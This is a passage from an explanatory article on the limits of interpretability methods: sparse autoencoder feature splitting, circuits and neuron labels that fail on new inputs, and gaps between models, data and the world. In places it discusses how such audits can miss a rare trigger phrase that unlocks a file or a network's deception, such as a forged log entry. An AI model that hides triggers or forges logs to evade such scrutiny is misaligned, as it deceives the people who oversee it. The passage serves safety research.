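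The ranking applies only to this score. If a feature that represents rhyme has no effect on whether the network releases a file, a description of that behavior can safely leave it out. But the same description may be useless for predicting the last word of a couplet, which the feature may decide. Greenspan and colleagues therefore define relevance relative to an observable and the scale at which researchers measure it.

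Separation of scales makes such omissions safe: fine details can vary within some range without materially changing the coarse behaviour. It was easy to check in the example because the contributions add up. In a real network, later layers combine features, so leaving out two features may materially change the behaviour even if leaving out either one alone would not.

Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic guarantee is reasonably achievable: given the coarse features, the neglected ones have only a small influence on the observable. Ideally, they want a strict bound on the effect of every neglected component. Only the strict bound would rule out a rare trigger, such as an odd phrase that unlocks a file.

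The way features are ranked can also hide such a phrase. A convenient method is to rank features by how much they vary across inputs and drop the ones that vary least. Suppose one feature is active on half of all inputs with a strength of 1, and another is active on one input in a million with a strength of 10. The rare feature's variance is 2,500 times smaller, so it would be among the first dropped, even if it detected the phrase. Greenspan and colleagues list a similar failure among the risks of their approach. They borrow the physics term "dangerously irrelevant" for a feature that shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour.

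Greenspan and colleagues also distinguish between two sources of structure. In implicit renormalization, the network itself separates coarse information from fine during training and use. Explicit renormalization is a simplification an analyst makes afterwards, with a tool such as an SAE.

Their clearest example of the implicit kind is the diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Heavy noise leaves only the overall composition visible, and textures and edges appear as the noise decreases, so the noise level provides a natural scale. Training gives language models no such scale. They represent things that change slowly, such as the topic and tone of a text, as well as the grammar of the current sentence, but it isn't obvious how to order all of their features from coarse to fine.

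An analyst's cutoff should match the finest structure the network has learned. With a finer cutoff, the tool may report distinctions that the network doesn't make.

### Feature splitting

With SAEs, it can be hard to tell whether a distinction comes from the network or the tool. A small SAE may have a single feature for "scientist", while a larger one trained on the same network has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, which researchers call feature splitting. The larger SAE may be showing finer structure in the network, or it may have divided one feature into three because it had more features available. PIBBSS lists this question in a call for research projects that accompanied the roadmap.

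*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the training objective alone can cause splitting. Suppose a text about Einstein produces an activation that is the sum of two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. An SAE with a feature for each direction activates both at strength 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2. A single feature pointing along the sum would reconstruct the activation equally well at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. If the SAE has unused features, adding this one therefore improves its score. With a wide enough dictionary, this can continue until every datapoint has its own feature.

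The objective also prevents an SAE from representing a category alongside its members. Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is, so a feature for Einstein can't coexist with one that is active for all scientists. The SAE has to split the "scientist" feature into narrower ones or make it inactive for Einstein, a gap that researchers call feature absorption. Dorrell checked about 3,700 features of an SAE for GPT-2 on the kind of text it was trained on, and none of the 14 million pairs broke the rule.

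The lack of a general "scientist" feature in a large SAE is therefore very weak evidence that the network has no such concept. But the proof covers an idealised SAE with the standard sparsity penalty, and other designs may behave differently.

Splitting sometimes stops. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on points that formed a cross, and it used only four, one for each arm. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. It tested whether feature counts grow in the same way, using small networks that had learned a few simple logical tasks and so had a limited number of meaningful features. As the SAEs were made up to 32 times wider, the number of features kept growing under a very weak sparsity penalty but levelled off under a stronger one. The strongest penalty suppressed the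 features entirely.

Dorrell's theory can explain the levelling off, because adding a feature stops being worthwhile once the remaining errors are all small compared with the penalty. But researchers choose the penalty, so a stable count doesn't prove they have found the network's own resolution. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* recommends comparing networks under identical settings, since absolute counts change with the SAE.

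*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that better reconstruction can't settle whether a split is real, and that researchers also need evidence about the model's own representation. One way to get that evidence is to set stricter requirements for the parts that a description leaves out. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this by dividing up a network's weights instead of its activations. They split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and trained the split so that the network needed only a few of them on any input. The network also had to give nearly the same output when any combination of the unneeded subcomponents was wholly or partly removed. During training, an algorithm searched for the removals that changed the output most.

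This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose a decomposition replaced one "scientist" subcomponent with a copy for Einstein and another for Turing. On a text about Einstein, only the Einstein copy would count as needed, but the output would also have to be correct with the Turing copy left in place. Since both copies respond to similar activations, keeping both would make the "scientist" signal too strong. This problem doesn't arise in an SAE, because it leaves the Turing feature inactive.

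Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. When they made up to eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. They saw the same pattern in several smaller models.

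This is good evidence that much of the splitting in transcoders comes from the tool. It is weaker evidence that the network has 6,500 to 7,000 natural parts, because the count also depends on the form the researchers chose for the subcomponents and on how rarely a subcomponent can be active and still count as in use. The method is one of the closest so far to a practical test for separation of scales, since it directly checks whether disturbing the neglected parts changes the output. But a search for damaging combinations can miss the worst one, so passing the test does not establish the bound that Greenspan and colleagues want.

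### Scale, distance and deception

Renormalizing a spin system starts from the distance between spins, but neural networks have no agreed equivalent. Two parts of a network might count as close if they process neighbouring words, are in adjacent layers or respond to similar inputs. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several possible scales, including noise level, length of text and how strongly a pattern varies. They expect any natural scale to combine several of these, and don't think the width of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can serve as the scale by itself.

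Even in physics, closeness depends on the choice of variables. Physicists can describe the Ising model at its critical point using variables other than spins. A smoothing step that combines only close neighbours in that description can combine distant spins when they translate it back into spins. Similarly, an analyst who starts from the wrong features could make a simple computation unreadable.

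Physical systems also tend to have much larger gaps between scales than networks do. A bridge 100 metres long is about a trillion times as long as an atom is wide, so atomic details can average out. The roadmap acknowledges that networks have no hierarchy of scales separated by many orders of magnitude, so it may be less clear where a coarse description should stop.

Similarities between networks and spin systems are not enough to show that the same methods will work on both. Erdmenger and colleagues measured how far an Ising model moves from its original state as renormalization removes spins, and how far the activations of a random network move from its input over successive layers. Both distances rose quickly and then levelled off. But the measure didn't register the phase transitions in the two-dimensional Ising model or the networks, so similar curves can conceal important differences.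 Erdmenger and colleagues also reject the idea that the analogy explains how networks learn, because training keeps adjusting a network's weights to improve its answers, whereas in renormalization the old couplings determine the new ones.

The guarantees therefore remain a goal. For future work, Greenspan and colleagues propose building a toy model whose coarse and fine structure are known in advance, and then a general tool for real networks.

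A working tool might still miss the concepts that matter most for safety. PIBBSS wants researchers to define deception more precisely to find out whether it separates from finer features at any scale. People would call a bluff in poker, a flattering lie and a forged log entry deceptive, but a network might handle each with different features and no shared variable. A coarse description would then contain nothing to label "deception", and it might omit the features that produced the forged entry. Researchers could make false log entries the observable instead of looking for deception, but they would need a way to recognise a false entry, and they would learn nothing about other kinds of deception.

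### Causal abstraction and natural latents

Causal abstraction, the theory behind swapping activations between two runs of a network, gives a different rule for what a description can omit. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses it to define when a readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Roughly, the algorithm can ignore a difference between two internal states if the difference doesn't affect any later value the algorithm tracks. For example, suppose a network is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and then of the state containing Houston. Its activations for the two cities may differ. If researchers can swap the part that represents the U.S. state between the runs and the network still outputs "Austin", the description can use the single value "Texas" for both.

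Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues allow for degrees of faithfulness. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise describes interpretability research on large models as a search for approximate abstractions. Researchers can already test this approach, but successful swaps on some inputs don't show how large the error could be on others. Greenspan and colleagues think renormalization could add a scale, a way to move between levels of detail, and bounds on the error.

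*Natural Latents* (2025) asks which summaries two observers could share even if they divide the world into different concepts. Its main example is a gas at a steady temperature. Suppose X₁, X₂ and so on are the detailed states of widely separated regions of the gas, and Λ is the temperature. Once someone knows Λ, the details of one region reveal nothing more about the others. This condition is called mediation. The other condition, redundancy, requires that each region reveal the temperature on its own:

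H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i,

where H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after someone has examined region i. A summary that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Observers who describe the gas in different terms should still be able to translate each other's word for temperature, and the paper argues that only natural latents guarantee this in general.

The topic of a long document could be a natural latent if nearly every paragraph revealed it. If a reader could tell from any one paragraph, with 99% confidence, which of two topics the document covered, about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the topic would remain. If the paragraphs had nothing else in common, a description could keep the topic and drop the rest without losing any information that connects the paragraphs.

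This is a promising way to look for concepts that people and networks share, but we can't use it to decide what is safe to omit. A password that appears in only one paragraph fails the redundancy condition, however important it is. A lie in an otherwise honest report could fail too, because the other paragraphs might contain no trace of it.

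## Whether an explanation holds on new inputs

Researchers train SAEs and label features using a sample of inputs. A description can therefore match the network closely on that sample but not on other inputs, even ones the network handles well.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. In the sample, the first varies between −10 and 10 and the second between −0.1 and 0.1, so a description that ignores the second number loses about 0.01% of the variance. If a new kind of text makes the second number vary as much as the first, the same description loses half the variance, although the network hasn't changed. An ordinary change of subject may be enough to cause this, even if nobody searches for such texts the way attackers search for paraphrases.

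### Simplified networks on harder brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations hold on new inputs. They used small transformers that had to predict the next closing bracket in strings such as ([]{}). The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep.

Each network had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head computes a query for the current position and a key for every position it can look back to, and it draws most on those whose keys best match the query. Here, the first layer worked out the depth (how many brackets were still open), and the second used it to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

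- Dimensionality reduction kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
- Clustering replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of averages.
- One-hot attention gave all of the attention to the best-matching position.

They fitted the reduced dimensions and the clusters to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no data.

They then compared each simplified network with the original. Some test strings had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but with different bracket types. On these, a simplified network with only four of the 32 dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified networks differed from it considerably. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of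 the time. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

The simplified keys and queries preserved whether a depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth, so the head often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. Distinguishing odd from even depths may be enough on easy strings.

One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on every test set except the deepest strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On some of those strings, the original found the right bracket but also gave too much attention to other brackets, and the simplification removed this flaw. This error is worse for a safety claim, because someone who relied on the simplification would expect the network to succeed where it fails.

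Part of the gap arises without any change in distribution. The near-perfect agreement came from an unusually easy test, in which the strings had familiar patterns and at most 30 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, almost all of them had new patterns, and the results were nearly the same as for long strings with unseen patterns.

Friedman and colleagues also found a gap in somewhat larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often in the unfamiliar languages, especially when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy these names cut agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in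 other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the next bracket.

Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of these gaps, but dimensionality reduction would still drop any essential feature that varies little.

### Circuits for variants of one task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found a similar problem with circuits for whole tasks, in models of up to 8 billion weights. In one task, a prompt listed which object was in which box and then asked what one of the boxes contained. The researchers scored circuits on a scale where 1 meant doing as well as the full model and 0 meant doing no better than the model with the circuit's parts disabled. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object scored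 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs, neither did.

Using a wider sample of inputs can raise a circuit's score without producing a better explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues used an equal mix of the two tasks to find a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits, so it probably combined two mechanisms. They recommend grouping inputs that seem to use the same parts of the model before looking for a circuit.

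Another remedy is to leave out the parts of a circuit that change with the sample. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies this to image classifiers. When the researchers repeated the search on unusual images of the same classes, the new circuits generally overlapped with the original ones more than ordinary circuits did with theirs, though the results varied widely on one dataset.

### Predicting a rule the training data left open

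Researchers can also ask whether examining a network's internals on familiar inputs reveals how it will behave on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of a single type of bracket. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested properly, like (()), or did neither, like ))(. A network could therefore classify them all correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for )(, which has equal counts but closes a bracket before opening one.

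All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. When tested on 1,000 strings like )(, 66 networks accepted every string, as a network that only counts brackets would, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18, all with one layer, accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule fails on familiar strings, so these networks must have used a different one there. Even a perfect description of their behaviour in training would not have included the first-bracket rule.

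To predict which rule a network would apply to new strings, Li and colleagues examined what each attention head attended to at the end of a familiar string. A string breaks the nesting rule wherever more brackets have closed than opened. If a head's attention separated such positions from the others in at least 80% of the relevant strings, the researchers predicted that the network would check nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. The method identified 68% of the networks that rejected most of them.

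The researchers also measured how often a predictor ranked a network that checked nesting above one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. On networks held out from the analysis, a predictor based on the attention heads scored 0.85, but one that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and one training setting scored 0.95. When the held-out networks had a combination of settings that was missing from the rest, the first predictor scored 0.73 and the second 0.54.

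A second test used 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. They could learn to front either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, which gives different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The presence of a head that attended to the main verb predicted that a network would front the main auxiliary with 76% precision, and it identified 85% of the networks that did so. These figures imply that about two thirds of all the networks followed this rule, so the precision is only somewhat better than predicting the rule for every network.

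### Why a pattern can predict a rule without implementing it

Li and colleagues then forced the heads in the bracket networks to attend equally to every position. Some networks had heads that, on the new strings, had attended mainly to the positions that broke the nesting rule. These networks became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply the rule. Other networks had heads that had switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. These networks became better at rejecting badly nested strings, so their heads had been working against the nesting rule even though they predicted it. In the question networks, disabling the predictive heads made almost no difference.

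Li and colleagues suggest that learning to check nesting might produce a recognisable attention pattern as a side effect. They compare this to genetics, where red hair is linked to how people respond to painkillers, but nobody would expect hair dye to change the response. The other possibility is that the heads help on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones.

Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of a network's drop was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the change in its accuracy on new strings. The networks may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. So if intervening on a component has little effect on ordinary text, that is only weak evidence that the component is unimportant on other inputs.

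Li and colleagues' method would be hard to apply to a single frontier model, because they knew the competing rules in advance and could check their predictions on hundreds of similar networks. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proves that, in an idealized limit, a network that generalizes well uses similar circuits for the same class of input in two domains, and distinct circuits for different classes. An auditor would need the converse, that a network with this pattern of circuits generalizes well.

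### One neuron in three collections of text

A neuron's label also depends on the text sampled. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model from Google, using different collections of text. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly were about the meaning of particular songs. On Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking out objects, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Each collection suggested a clear label for the neuron, but the labels were unrelated.

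The researchers repeated this with 25 neurons and four collections, and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activations, which are not expected to represent concepts.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The sentences furthest along any given direction therefore tend to be close to each other and share a topic. A different collection has different sentences at its edge. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns.

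Some directions do keep their meaning across collections. The researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends in one collection were absent from at least one other.

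### Sparse features from different data

SAEs may not solve this problem. They search for a network's features instead of taking its neurons as given, but they search in a particular dataset. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One learned from web text and the other from conversations with chatbots.

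| SAE trained on | Tested on | Variance explained | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 81% | 0.39 |
| Web text | Conversations | 75% | 0.50 |
| Web text | Web text | 81% | 0.28 |
| Conversations | Web text | 74% | 0.62 |

On conversations, the web-text SAE explained only six percentage points less of the variance than the conversation SAE. The difference was much larger for refusal, a concept that matters for safety. To find a direction associated with refusal, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation at the end of harmless requests from its average at the end of harmful ones. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature from the conversation SAE did. One of the web-text SAE's three most important features for this reconstruction was active on line breaks, often in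 writing about chemistry.

The researchers think harmful requests are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a feature for them. The training data mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on conversations run through the original Qwen model, before its chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text run through the chat model. The study used one small model and one SAE per dataset, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or SAEs.

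*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) predicts which features an SAE should still find when its training data changes. The paper assumes that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, and proves that, under certain conditions, an SAE of limited size recovers the ones most common in its training data. Two SAEs trained on different data should then share the features that are common in both datasets. The conditions are needed because, for example, if every text about Texas were also about law, no SAE could tell the two apart.

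Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five datasets, using two models that turn texts into vectors. Pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation, most pairs shared no directions and none shared more than 15%. Sparse features therefore depend on the data much less than the directions that Friedman and colleagues' dimensionality reduction keeps, but many still change from one dataset to another.

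Some of these features would have changed even if the dataset had stayed the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, shared only 30% of their features when their random initializations differed. Peng and colleagues used different models and SAEs, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a study of datasets needs this kind of baseline. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that features became more reproducible as the training data grew.

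The unstable features may not matter much on average. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which reappear across random starts contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. Most of the others respond to rare surface details of the text. A safety researcher still can't discard them, because some of those details could be important, such as an odd phrase that unlocks a file.

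Even a stable feature may detect its concept less well on new data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that probes trained directly on the activations did better than these features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that a feature that stays inactive on unfamiliar inputs is not necessarily precise, since it may also miss many familiar examples of its concept.

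Other results are more encouraging. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers that used SAE features did better on unfamiliar kinds of images than classifiers that used the original activations, except with one older type of network. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary for several language models. The same features tended to be active across the models, and this overlap hardly changed on a Wikipedia collection outside the dictionary's training data. However, people can still mislabel a feature that is active across the models.

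*FaithfulSAE* (2025) attributes some of the instability to text that is unfamiliar to the model, which may lead an SAE to learn "fake features" of the dataset. It proposes training the SAE on text the model generated itself. This should suit the model better, but users may enter text that the model would never generate.

### A guarantee for neuron labels

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labeling a neuron as machine learning in reverse. Developers usually search for a network that matches fixed labels, while researchers labeling a neuron search a list of candidate labels for the one that best matches it. Both measure the match on a sample, so the theory that bounds how much a trained network's accuracy can drop on new data also applies to labels.

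Suppose researchers score each label by how often it agrees with the neuron about whether an image contains the concept. With n images and m candidate labels, the guarantee is

|agreement in the sample − true agreement| ≤ √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

for every label at once, except with probability δ. For 10,000 images, 1,000 labels and a δ of 5%, the limit is 0.023. The label with the highest score is therefore at most 0.046 worse than the best label on the list. Using a million labels would raise the limit only to 0.030, and using four times as many images would halve it.

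The guarantee is much weaker for rare concepts if the score depends only on images that contain the concept, as recall does (the share of those images that activate the neuron). If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, the sample contains about ten examples, and the limit rises to 0.73, which is almost useless. Bringing it back down to 0.023 would take about ten million images. Agreement avoids this problem but can be misleading. If a neuron counts as active on 5% of images, a label for something that never appears matches the neuron's activity 95% of the time.

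The guarantee also requires the sample to be drawn at random from the distribution the claim is about. The "true agreement" in the formula is an average over that distribution, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any other. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent cloudy areas in the lungs but actually responds to a hospital's markings. If the two nearly always occur together at that hospital, the wrong label can score 98%, and a larger sample from there will only confirm that score. Calculations on these scans can't rule out a drop in agreement on later ones. If 10% of the later scans come from a hospital without the markings, the label could be wrong on all of them, which would reduce the agreement to 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%.

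*A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) proves a related guarantee for simple formulas that imitate a network near one input. The guarantee is stronger when each formula covers a wide neighbourhood that overlaps with others, because a formula for a tiny neighbourhood is based on very few data points. It too assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones.

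Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They draw 100 new samples from the original images, with repetition, label the neuron each time, and report a set of likely labels instead of one. For one image network, the most common label appeared in 67% of the runs on average with one labeling method and 79% with another. For a different network, the second method's average was only 28%. These results show how much a label depends on chance in the choice of images, but not how it would change with a different collection, because every run draws from the same one. Resampling the Quora questions a hundred times could produce the label "meanings of songs" for neuron 221 every time. Repeating the analysis on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues advise, would have exposed that mistake, because the Wikipedia passages gave a different answer.

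## How well the data represent the world

A description can match a network on every dataset researchers have and still mislead them, because those datasets may all misrepresent the world in the same way. How much this matters depends on whether the researchers want to predict what the network will do once people start using it, or to learn something about the world from it, such as which patients are most likely to die of a disease.

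To predict a network's behaviour, researchers need a description of the network that holds on the inputs it will receive. The network's answers don't have to be true for this. To learn about the world from the network, researchers also need evidence that its answers are true.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The best-known example of the difference between the data and the world comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.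 The team decided not to use the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could check what else it had learned.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate term for each feature of a patient, plus terms for some pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

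where a higher score means a higher predicted risk, and a doctor can look at each f as a graph. The term for asthma lowered the score. This reading involved no approximation, since the graph is the part of the model that deals with asthma alone. It was also right about the patients in the records, but it would have been a dangerous guide to treatment.

For example, suppose that with ordinary care, pneumonia would kill 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with it, and that intensive care cuts either risk by three quarters. If a hospital gives intensive care to every asthmatic patient and nobody else, its records will show that 5% of asthmatic patients died and 10% of the others. A model that learns these figures will do well on new patients from the same hospital, because they receive the same treatment. But if the hospital starts using the model to decide who can do without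 intensive care, asthmatic patients will get ordinary care and 20% of them will die, four times as many as the model predicts.

A doctor who notices the asthma term can delete it or redraw it, which is an advantage over an unreadable network. But the doctor needs to know about asthma from somewhere other than the model and its data. If the misleading term had been about a condition that doctors knew little about, they might well have believed it. Deleting the term also doesn't make the prediction correct. In the invented hospital, the edited model would predict a risk of 10% for asthmatic patients, half their true risk with ordinary care.

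### Adding up the gaps

The errors in the chain from description to world usually have no common unit, but they do when every link gives an answer to the same numerical question. Here, the question is how likely an asthmatic patient is to die with ordinary care. A distance d counts as a metric only if a detour is never shorter than the direct route, a rule called the triangle inequality: d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). Applying it twice gives

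d(description, world) ≤ d(description, network) + d(network, data) + d(data, world).

Suppose a description of a network puts the risk at 7%, the network itself gives 6%, the data show 5%, and the truth is 20%. The gaps are 1, 1 and 15 percentage points, and gaps of these sizes can put the description off by at most 17 points. It is off by only 13 because the two small gaps happen to offset part of the large one. Interpretability research can close only the gap between the description and the network. In this example, making the description perfectly faithful to the network would change its estimate to 6% and increase its error to 14 points.

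The inequality also means that the total error is at least the largest gap minus the other two, which is 13 points here. If the description is close to the network and the network is close to the data, but the data are far from the world, then the description must be wrong about the world.

Some common measures of error, such as squared error and Kullback–Leibler divergence, can't be added in this way. For example, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are both 1, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. Absolute differences and root mean squared error can be added this way.

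The size of the last gap depends on both the question and the data. If the hospital keeps its admission policy and only wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die next year, the true answer is 5%, and the gap between the data and the world disappears. Nobody can work out the size of the gap from the records alone if they omit who received intensive care.

### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people's ability to understand the world through a neural network depends mainly on how much scientific and empirical evidence connects the network to the phenomenon it is about. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and thinks it limits understanding more than opacity does.

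Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has no hidden parts. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, although the rule allowed every coin to be in a minority among its neighbours. The model shows how mild preferences alone could produce segregation, but not that they did so in any real city. We could settle that with evidence about how people actually choose where to live, but not with more knowledge of the coins or the program.

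Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One network identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so the patterns the network finds can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mainly on white skin, and the evidence doesn't extend to other patients.
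- Another, called deep patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.
- The third guesses sexual orientation from faces. Shown one gay and one straight person from a dating site, with five photos of each, it picked correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But many of the features it used were matters of grooming or of how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones.

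People learn the most from the melanoma network and the least from the face network. All three networks are equally opaque, so Sullivan attributes the difference to the evidence linking each network to the phenomenon it models.

Critics reply that this comparison shows only that links matter. To show that opacity doesn't matter, Sullivan would need to compare networks with equally good links and different degrees of opacity. They also object to Sullivan's analogy with a climate scientist who uses a program to compute factorials without knowing how it does so. The scientist can do this because everyone knows what a factorial is, but nobody has a comparable definition of the function a trained network computes.

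Their best objection is that the two problems are hard to separate, because researchers often have to look inside a network to find out whether it relies on the right features. Sullivan partly agrees, and gives the example of a network that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, which a map of the pixels it relies on can reveal. They disagree mostly about how much researchers need to know about a network's inner workings. In the pneumonia case, researchers needed both readable rules to expose the problem and facts about hospitals to explain it.

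Sullivan likens machine learning models to toy models such as Schelling's, which propose a mechanism. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, suggests treating them instead as phenomenological models, which capture regularities in observations without proposing what causes them. On this view, "asthmatic patients died less often" is a sound result, and the mistake is to read a cause into it.

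Other philosophers put more weight on testing. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations of opaque models can lead to scientific insight if researchers acknowledge the approximation and validate the results rigorously. *Put it to the Test* (2025) likewise argues that explanations should be testable. "Asthma protects patients" is testable, because it implies that asthmatic patients would also do better with ordinary care. But the invented hospital could not test it from its own records, because none of its asthmatic patients received ordinary care. It would need records from a hospital with a different policy.

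### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers face the same choice between model and world when they pick a formula for explaining a prediction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order. It therefore needs a prediction even when some features are still unknown.

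There are two common ways to fill in the unknown features. The interventional method draws their values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features' values. The observational method draws values that usually occur with the known ones.

Take an invented lender whose model gives a score of 2 × income and ignores rent. Income and rent are both in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is 0.9. For an applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both, the score is 2. The interventional method credits all 2 points to income. With the observational method, learning the rent first raises the expected income to 0.9 and the expected score to 1.8, and learning the income then adds 0.2. In the other order, income adds 2 and rent adds nothing. The averages are

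income: (0.2 + 2) / 2 = 1.1

rent: (1.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.9.

The observational method gives rent almost half of the credit, although the model never uses it. Moving to a more expensive flat would not improve an applicant's score, so the interventional answer is the right one for applicants. An economist who wanted to know which facts about people carry information about the score might prefer the observational answer. Chen and colleagues concluded that neither method is better in general. Their examples were loan applications, where explanations should be true to the model, and the search for genes involved in a disease, where explanations should be true to the data.

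An interpretation can match the data and still be wrong about the world. In the pneumonia records, both methods could indicate that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out when researchers can draw conclusions about the world from a model. Their starting point is the best possible predictor, which for many tasks gives the true average outcome for every combination of features. Researchers first have to show that this ideal predictor would answer their question. If it would, the error of their actual answer has two parts:

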